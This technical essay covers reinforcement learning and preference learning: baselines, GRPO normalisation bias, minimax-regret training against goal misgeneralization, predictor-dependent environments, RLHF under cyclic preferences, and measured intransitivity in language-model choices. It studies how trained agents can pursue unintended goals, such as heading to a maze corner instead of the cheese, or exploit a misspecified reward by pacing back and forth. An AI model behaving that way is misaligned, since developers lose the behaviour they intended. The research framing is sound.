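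Now subtract the same number b, called a baseline, from every reward. The expected update changes by

−b · Σ π(a) · ∇log π(a) = −b · Σ ∇π(a) = −b · ∇(Σ π(a)) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline may differ from one situation to another, since the proof applies to each separately, but it must not depend on the action. Even the best achievable reward in each situation would cancel, just as the best payoff in each state cancelled out of expected regret.

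Subtracting a baseline from rewards is meant to reduce noise in training updates. *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) cites a 1992 paper by Williams to support the claim that updates weighted by raw rewards can vary greatly from sample to sample. If two answers earn 100 and 101, training on raw rewards raises the probability of whichever one the agent happens to try. With a baseline of 100.5, training lowers the probability of the first answer and raises that of the second.

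### Dividing by the spread of a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes its baseline from a group of attempts. A language model writes G answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores answer i by the formula that *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025) sets out:

score of i = (R_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

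Here R_i is the answer's reward and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The group mean includes R_i, so it isn't quite independent of the action. Without the division, this dependence would only shrink the expected update to (1 − 1/G) of its usual size, because the other answers act as an ordinary baseline.

The division matters more. *PearlVLA* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes the resulting update as a biased stand-in for the gradient of expected reward. If every reward is 0 or 1, the bias doesn't change the direction of the expected update on a single prompt. Being right raises an answer's score by the same average amount whatever the answer is, so the update still favours answers in proportion to their chance of being right.

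*GradAlign* (2026) shows that this can fail when rewards take more than two values. In a group of two, dividing by the spread leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. Suppose three answers earn 0, 1 and 10, and the model is equally likely to write each. The true gradient makes the middle answer less likely, because 1 is below the average of 11/3. Under GRPO with groups of two, the middle answer is as likely to be paired with the 0 as with the 10, so its average score is zero.

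The best answer still wins in that example, but it may not if rewards are random. Let A, B and C in the three-act table be three answers, and let the columns be the marks from three equally likely graders. One grader marks both answers in a pair. As with the fund manager's choices, B usually beats A, C usually beats B, and A usually beats C. If the model writes the answers with probabilities a, b and c, their average scores are:

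- A: (c − b)/3
- B: (a − c)/3
- C: (b − a)/3

A model that mostly writes A shifts towards B, then towards C, and then back towards A. Without dividing by the spread, it would settle on C, which has the highest average mark. With the division, GRPO with groups of two favours whichever answer is more likely to win, so its preferences cycle. This still happens if each answer gets its own randomly chosen grader, because B then beats A with a probability of 5/9 and the other two winning probabilities stay at 2/3. With separate graders, larger groups reduce the problem because the spread approaches a single number for the prompt, and dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the order of the answers.

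Even in large groups, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt counts. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the standard deviation approaches √(p(1 − p)) as the group grows. A small gain in p then counts about 3.6 times as much at 98% as at 50%. In effect, the algorithm maximizes the sum of 2·arcsin(√p) over the prompts instead of the sum of p. That sum still gives each policy a single score, so ranking policies by it can't produce a cycle.

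Some versions of the method also discard groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that the remaining scores are biased and that dividing by the spread rescales the bias without removing it. With groups of two, every remaining group has one right answer and one wrong one, so the right answer scores 0.5 above the mean whether the model's true success rate is 10% or 90%. The discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update, so this bias also changes the balance between hard and easy prompts but not which answer gains on a given prompt.

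*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) proves that when a model is trained on several objectives, normalizing each one separately replaces the developer's intended weights with weights that depend on the current policy. If speed and safety have equal weights but speed scores vary ten times as much within the group, safety gets 10/11 of the effective weight. The effective weights change during training because the spread of scores changes with the agent's behaviour. Combining the objectives before normalizing preserves the intended weights.

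### Training against the worst regret

Minimax-regret training applies Savage's rule to policies. A process called the adversary searches for environments where the agent falls furthest short of the best policy, and the agent then trains in them. Dennis and colleagues introduced the approach in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). The best achievable reward in a new environment is usually unknown, so they trained a second agent and estimated regret as its highest reward minus the first agent's average reward. An adversary that minimized the first agent's reward could build impossible environments, but these wouldn't help an adversary that maximizes estimated regret, because the second agent would fail too and the estimate would be zero.

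*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses this method against goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In the main example, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese.

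Their first theorem shows how ordinary training allows this. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of reward on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may leave it with that habit. After training, it may fail in every maze where the cheese is elsewhere.

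Minimax regret rules this out, according to the second theorem. A mouse that sees the whole maze could take the best route in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in each maze, and so in any mixture of mazes. The proof assumes that the adversary can find mazes where the two goals conflict and that the rewards there are correct. The theorem also comes close to restating the definition of robustness, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that only such a policy is within 0.01 of the best under every mixture. The practical question is whether training can find such a policy.

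They tested this on three tasks in 13-by-13 mazes, varying the share of training mazes in which the goals conflict from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The last column gives the approximate share at which ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes began to produce the intended goal:

| Task | Intended goal | Unintended goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
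| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, the mice still did well on ordinary mazes and pursued the unintended goal in the others, so they hadn't simply failed to learn.

The experiment compared ordinary training with two regret-based methods. One, PLR, keeps a store of the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of these mazes. Each regret-based method used either the exact best reward, which the researchers computed for each maze, or an estimate based on the highest reward the agent had earned there. In the corner task, every regret-based version learned the intended goal at a share of 1%, and some did at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regrets did well in all three tasks at every share above zero.

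Extra training doesn't explain the difference, although regret-based runs took roughly twice as long. In the dish task, 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did less to prevent the error at low shares than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods. That task also made the error easier, because the mouse's input encoded the dish six times and the cheese once. Even ordinary training was fairly robust when the input encoded each once.

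Every regret-based method except ACCEL with exact regrets also produced the wrong goal when the share fell below some threshold. At a share of zero, ACCEL worked only when its edits could create mazes in which the goals conflict. In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regrets did worse than ordinary training. Chests were scarce in the mazes that mattered, so the agent rarely earned a high reward there by chance, and the regret estimates were therefore too low.

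Choosing mazes for the lowest reward instead of the highest regret didn't help. For most training mixtures in the corner task, about 80% of the mazes the adversary stored were impossible to solve, compared with about 18% of the ordinary mazes with cheese in the corner. The mice performed poorly even in ordinary mazes. Savage's objection to maximin, that a loss nobody can avoid shouldn't determine the decision, applies here.

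### How the allowed policies change the winner

The guarantee is simplest when the agent can see which environment it is in. If A, B and C in the three-act table are policies and the columns are environments, the agent can follow A in the first, B in the second and C in the third, and it never has any regret. In each environment it prefers whatever has the highest payoff, so its preferences there are transitive.

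If the agent can't see the environment and must follow one of the three policies throughout, B and C again tie with a largest regret of 3, and training may select either. If the agent's design rules out C, training selects A. A developer who enlarges a neural network or forbids some behaviour can therefore change which of two existing policies ranks higher, even though the rewards of those two policies stay the same.

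The second agent in Dennis and colleagues' method has a similar effect. If it had learned only A and stopped improving, the first agent could reduce its measured regret to zero by copying A, while B would have a measured regret of 3 and C of 1. If the second agent were stuck on B instead, B would win. Measured regret approaches true regret only if the second agent keeps finding the best policy for each environment.

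Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to agents that can't see everything, but with a weaker guarantee. The agent may fall short by an extra amount, equal to the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest regret achievable after training. If only A, B and C are allowed and the agent is always in the second environment after training, this amount is 3 − 0 = 3. An agent that learned C gets 4 there when B would have given 7, so it falls short by the full 3.

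Learning can also stall once an agent reaches the lowest possible worst-case regret, because the adversary keeps choosing environments where no further reduction is possible. Beukman and colleagues pointed this out in 2024 in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. If a variant of C yielded 5 instead of 4 in the first environment, its largest regret would still be 3, in the second environment. The adversary would keep choosing that one, so the agent would have no incentive to adopt the improvement. The paper refines the rule to let learning continue in such cases.

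### Learners that face a predictor

Some environments respond to the policy itself. For example, other drivers may learn that a self-driving car is cautious and start cutting in front of it. A trial in which the car drove cautiously on randomly chosen days wouldn't reveal this, because other drivers wouldn't know which days those were. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn a value for each action in such environments. It proves that if such an agent settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable, meaning that every action it uses is at least as good as any alternative, given that the agent follows the policy.

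The proof has two conditions. First, in the long run, the agent must almost always take an action whose estimated value is close to the highest. Second, if its policy converges, its estimates must converge to the true values under that policy. Standard methods such as Q-learning meet the second condition if they keep a separate estimate for each action in each situation, try every action infinitely often, use suitable learning rates, and face an environment that responds continuously to the policy. If the estimates are accurate only for actions the agent keeps trying, the actions it uses must still be equally good, but an action it has abandoned may be better.

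In this version of Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on p, the probability that the agent takes one box. Taking one box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5, so the agent learns to take both and earns 5. But a policy earns 5 + 5p on average, so the agent would do best by always taking one box, which earns 10. The agent misses this because when it tries the other action, the prediction still reflects its usual behaviour. If the predictor instead foresaw each action with fixed accuracy, this would be an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

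Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods for later work, but the formula for ∇J shows how these methods behave in this example. The formula treats r(a) as fixed, so it compares the actions under the current prediction. Taking both boxes is then worth 5 more, which gives a slope of −5 and lowers p. But raising p also makes the prediction more favorable, which adds 10 to the reward per unit of p, so the true slope is +5. Adding a baseline cannot correct this, because it leaves the expected update unchanged.

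A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously, but the agent may never reach one. In the symmetrical version of Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value, apart from occasional experiments, never mixes evenly, so it never settles. A "softmax" agent, which is more likely to take an action the higher its estimated value, can learn to mix. In an asymmetrical version, it reliably learned the best policy, which is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, when it reduced its randomness slowly enough.

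Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which a softmax agent almost surely never settles. The only ratifiable policy is an even mixture of the three actions, but learning pushes the agent away from it. Even the long-run share of each action may not converge. They simulated agents playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose each action with the same probability as the agent, where the penalty for a loss was ten times the reward for a win. The agents moved around the three actions in ever longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that these agents never settle, but have not proved it.

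Later research on "performative" reinforcement learning studies the same difficulty. It centers on stable policies, meaning policies that are optimal in the environment they bring about. For a single decision, a stable policy is the same as a ratifiable one. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) considers an agent that draws a policy at random at the start of each episode. The mixture of all the policies used in training approaches a local form of stability no matter how the environment responds, although the latest policy may keep changing. Sometimes no mixture can achieve the stronger form, in which no alternative policy would do better on average in the same environments.

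A stable policy also may not be the best one, as taking both boxes illustrates. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for seeking only stable policies and calls for an algorithm that finds the best one. According to Mandal, policy-gradient methods can now do so, but only if the problem meets extra conditions.

Another response is to score whole policies and let the prediction depend on the policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that does this and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value. In a Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 1, the agent takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 55%. The agent had the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so the result shows the benefit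 of comparing policies but doesn't show that an agent can learn to compare them from experience.

### Regret over whole policies and regret at every step

Minimax regret can also make an agent abandon its plans, depending on whether the algorithm scores whole policies or single steps. Suppose an agent walks down a corridor where the first door leads to C and a fork further on leads to A or B. The payoffs match the three-act table, except that C yields 3.9 in every state, which breaks its tie with B. The agent can't see the state.

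When training compares the three complete routes, the largest regret is 3.9 for A, 3 for B and 3.1 for C. B has the smallest, so the trained agent walks past the first door and takes B. The agent makes no more comparisons on the way, so losing C from the menu has no effect.

An agent that recalculates regret at every step also heads for B. Once it has passed the first door, it abandons that plan for A, just as the agent that rejected C one day switched to A the next. An agent that can foresee the switch treats the first door as a choice between C and A, with largest regrets of 1.1 and 3.9, and takes C:

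| How the agent uses regret | Where it ends up |
|---|---|
| Training compares whole routes once | B |
| The agent recalculates at each step without looking ahead | A |
| The agent recalculates at each step and looks ahead | C |

An agent that maximizes expected reward, with the three states equally likely, chooses C under all three procedures, because closing a door doesn't change the value of the options behind the other doors. Recalculation can therefore cause problems only when an option's score depends on which other options are available.

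An agent that must recalculate can still keep to its plan by measuring regret against the original best payoffs. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that does something similar with evidence, although it uses worst-case value, not regret. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent keeps their value as a fixed amount in its later calculations, so its new evaluation stays consistent with its original plan.

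Whole-policy training gives this protection only while the developer keeps the policy it produced. If she later removes C from the allowed policies and retrains, training compares only A and B and selects A.

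## Learning an AI agent's goal from comparisons that may cycle

All these training methods start from a reward, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a good summary. Language model developers therefore often show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward to the judgments. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. It replaces pairwise preferences with one score per answer, which loses information if the preferences cycle.

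### Fitting one score to each answer

The standard method uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer y a score r(y) and assumes that people prefer y to z with probability

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(y) − r(z)])

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. An algorithm adjusts the scores to make the observed judgments as probable as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write answers with high scores.

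*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that no scores, including these, can represent a cycle. Yet a group's preferences can cycle even if every member's preferences are transitive. Suppose each column of the three-act table shows how much one of three people values answers A, B and C. Two of them prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*.

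If the developer compares each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against the answers in the data, but not necessarily the win rate within each pair. Here every answer wins 2/3 of its comparisons with one rival and 1/3 with the other, so each has an average win rate of 1/2.

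The scores change if one answer is more common than the others. Suppose it makes up half of the answers that the developer draws for comparison, and the other two make up a quarter each:

| Most common answer | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| B | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.17 | −0.17 | 0 |

The highest score goes to whichever answer beats the most common one. In the first row, the scores imply that 58% of people prefer B to C, when only a third do. A language model trained on these scores would learn to write B. If the developer then collected new comparisons from that model, B would be the most common answer and C would get the highest score. Each round's ranking is transitive, but the top-ranked answer can move around the cycle from one round to the next. Munos and colleagues prove that the scores depend on the sampled answers whenever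 the Bradley-Terry model can't fit the preferences exactly.

Even when the scores fit people's preferences perfectly, the policy with the highest average score may lose most comparisons. In another of their examples, three answers have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. A policy that writes the first answer 2/3 of the time and the second 1/3 of the time averages 0.73, above the third answer's 0.69. But people prefer the third answer to this policy's output 50.5% of the time. The second answer's large lead raises the policy's average, but that answer can win only the third of comparisons in which it appears.

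### A policy that no other policy beats

Munos and colleagues propose keeping the pairwise preferences. They train a preference model that reads two answers and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. They then look for a policy π whose win rate against its toughest opponent π′ is as high as possible:

π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π beats π′)]

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) describes this as a game in which the two policies' win rates add up to 1. Because the game is symmetric, the best policy wins on average at least half of its comparisons against every opponent. Munos and colleagues call the approach Nash learning because two copies of this policy form a Nash equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the name "von Neumann winner" for the policy.

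The mathematics is the same as for Fishburn's unbeaten mixture, with φ(y, z) = P(y over z) − 1/2 as the score for each pair of answers. A policy with a win rate of at least 1/2 against every opponent is a mixture that nothing beats. For the three people above, all three margins are 1/6, so the policy produces each answer a third of the time.

Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture can reflect disagreement better than a single answer. In their example, the first of three groups always prefers B to A, the second always prefers A to C, and the third always prefers C to B. Each group splits evenly on the other two pairs. The results depend on the groups' sizes:

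| Sizes of the three groups | Answer with the highest fitted reward | Nash policy for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 32%, 34%, 34% | A | 34%, 34%, 32% |
| 36%, 32%, 32% | B | 32%, 32%, 36% |

A small change in the population switches the reward-maximizing policy from always writing A to always writing B, while the Nash policy hardly changes.

Developers can use self-play to find such a policy. The language model writes one answer, an opponent writes another, and the model's reward is its predicted chance of winning. If the opponent is the latest version of the model, training may go round the cycle. With many game-solving algorithms, only the average of all past policies converges, and storing many versions of a large model is impractical. Munos and colleagues instead use an opponent that blends the current model with the original one. They prove that the latest policy then converges, at least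 when the algorithm stores a separate probability for each answer.

It converges to the equilibrium of a modified game that penalizes both policies for moving away from the original model. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) uses a similar penalty for diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. Because of this penalty, the result depends partly on the original model's behavior.

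Nash learning has drawbacks even without the penalty. The policy may randomize, so two users who ask the same question may get different answers. In the three-person example, for any answer the policy writes, there is another that two of the three people would prefer.

The mixture can also change when a new answer becomes available. With only A and B, the policy always writes B. Adding C raises A's probability from zero to a third. If the options are single answers, which are what a user sees, this violates contraction consistency, because the policy sometimes picks A from the larger menu but never from the smaller one. There is no violation if the options are whole mixtures, because a mixture that includes C isn't on the smaller menu. Adding an exact copy of C would only split C's third of the probability between the two, whereas copies of C in the data for a fitted reward would raise A's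 score.

Win rates also leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. If the three people's values can be compared with one another, always writing C gives them an average value of 4, while the even mixture gives 3.67, but this difference can't be calculated from the pairwise win rates alone.

### Judging behaviour by its regret

Developers also ask people to compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, such as a robot moving across a room, and usually assume that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best it could have done.

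At each step, the agent's regret is the value of the best available action minus the value of the action it takes, assuming it acts as well as possible afterwards. A clip's regret is the sum over its steps. The model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with the negative of each clip's regret as its score.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example in which two clips both have a total reward of −2, but one has a regret of 4. These figures would fit an agent that loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the goal. In the second, which has the regret of 4, it takes two steps away and ends up four steps further from the goal than in the first. If people judge by total reward, they should split evenly between the clips. If they judge by regret, the formula predicts that about 98% will prefer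 the first.

This kind of regret doesn't produce cycles, because it measures each clip against the best behaviour available to the agent in that clip, not against the other clip. Each clip therefore keeps the same score in every comparison. The ranking can still change if the agent gains new actions. For example, opening a shortcut near the start of one clip raises that clip's regret, even though the behaviour shown is the same.

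Knox and colleagues tested both models on preferences collected from people. They fitted rewards to varying amounts of this data and compared how well those rewards performed. The regret model described people's preferences better and led to better performance. Knox and colleagues left tests with deep learning for later work.

The wrong assumption can produce a misleading reward. Suppose people judge the clips above by regret, but the learner assumes that they judge by total reward. The learner concludes that a step towards the goal earns 0 and a step away earns −2, although every step earns −1. An agent trained on these numbers still walks to the goal. But suppose a tunnel opens one step in the wrong direction and shortens the trip from ten steps to three. Under the true reward, the tunnel route is better, at −3 against −10. The learned reward still measures behaviour against what was best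 before the tunnel opened, so it gives 0 for the old route and −2 for the step to the tunnel, and the agent ignores the tunnel.

Another problem is that adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length. The learned reward could therefore just as well be 1.5 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away. An agent could then earn 1 for every two steps by walking back and forth, and would do better by never reaching the goal. Under the regret model, this reward would fit the judgments badly, because reaching the goal would count as a mistake.

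### How often language models cycle

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) also tested whether language models' own choices form cycles. They asked 23 models to choose between two options at a time from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They asked each question with the options in both orders, combined the answers, and checked random sets of three outcomes for cycles. If a model chose by coin flip, 25% of these sets would form a cycle.

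Other studies use language models as judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare answers to varied instructions, also showing each pair in both orders. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small models compare the readability of school texts and the quality of student essays. They counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order.

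Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios and corrected for the effect of order. Whenever the first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C, they checked whether the model also chose A over C. A model choosing at random would fail this check half the time.

| Study | Measure | Result |
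|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Cycles among outcomes | Below 1% for the largest models |
| Xu and colleagues | Violations of transitivity | GPT-4-Turbo 4–8%, GPT-3.5-Turbo 21–23% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Cycles among answers | GPT-4o 4.7%, Llama-4 12.2%, Gemini-2.5 15.3% |
| Buchanan and Foster | Chains that the third choice breaks | Claude 4.5 Haiku 14.3%, the others 0–4.3% |
| Brocai and Becker | Strict cycles among texts | 0.0% for all six models |

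*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) similarly summarizes earlier studies of judges as finding that intransitivity is common, varies by model and task, and is worse for weaker judges.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave choices consequences by requiring 20 models to begin the task they picked. When the models chose among questions to answer, the choices of more capable models cycled less, with a correlation of −0.67. Excluding models that strongly favoured options in one position weakened the correlation only slightly, to −0.60. When the models chose among professional tasks, the correlation with the same kind of exclusion was −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance.

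### Order, noise and menus

The order in which options are presented can produce cycles even when a model has no preference between them. If the model always picks the first option and the order is random, its choices are random too. Llama 3.3 70B came close to this in the tests with professional tasks, where Wang and colleagues estimated that it favoured the first option by 257 to 1.

Xu and colleagues found more violations of transitivity where a judge's verdicts depended more on the order in which it saw the answers (position bias). With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, order affected at least one of the three verdicts for over 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo sometimes violated transitivity even when order made no difference, so position bias wasn't the only cause. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but led to more violations.

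Brocai and Becker found no cycles partly because of how they treated ties. A cycle counts only if the judge gives six consistent verdicts, two for each pair. In most of the remaining violations, the judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C. This happened in 3.6% to 29.3% of sets, depending on the model and the texts. It is reasonable for a judge that can't detect small differences but can detect their sum.

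Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If each item had one score and every choice added the same kind of noise, a model that picked A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time would pick A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this condition more than such noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed.

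A rate of 75% would break the condition without creating a cycle, so this test is stricter than counting cycles. The test also assumes that all items are equally noisy. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own amount of noise, so it can break the condition even when its ranking is transitive.

But some of the violations were real cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches at random between several transitive rankings, like the academic whose ranking of meeting places changed from day to day. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did, especially for the moral dilemmas and half-lives. On factual questions, the extra rankings reflect confusion rather than values. For example,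 DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across items could produce the same pattern as a mixture of rankings.

Changing the menu has a clearer effect. Some benchmarks rank AI systems by their win rate against one fixed baseline system. When Xu and colleagues used each of 20 systems as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the systems kept the same rank throughout, even though the systems' overall win rates contained no cycles.

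Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either of the original two. This changed every model's odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. On a scale where 1 means no change, the average score ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. For a single comparison, a score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15. Gemma 4 still passed 96.8% of the transitivity checks. The extra portfolio mostly changed the strength of a preference rather than its direction, so it would change a model's pick mainly when the original choice was close.

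### What a low cycle rate leaves open

A low rate of cycles is evidence that one ranking fits most of a model's choices among the options tested. It is also evidence against rules that would often produce cycles among ordinary outcomes, such as judging one pair by speed, another by safety and a third by beauty.

A low cycle count doesn't show that the model maximizes expected utility. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles among outcomes that had no states attached. When each option has only one possible outcome, an agent that follows minimax regret or regret theory chooses the better outcome, so it would never cycle in this test. The portfolios in Buchanan and Foster's study were risky, but their descriptions didn't specify which returns would occur together, so a model couldn't compare the portfolios state by state.

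A test of regret theory would need to show payoffs by state and rearrange them, as Birnbaum and Diecidue did with people. A test of causal decision theory or benchmark theory would need payoffs that depend on a prediction of the model's choice. None of these studies included either test.

A low average cycle rate also offers limited protection against a trader who can choose which options to offer. A list of 500 outcomes contains about 20.7 million sets of three, so a cycle rate of 1% would still mean about 207,000 cycles. Cycles caused by noise may disappear when the trader repeats the offers, but one that persists is enough for the trader to exploit the agent.
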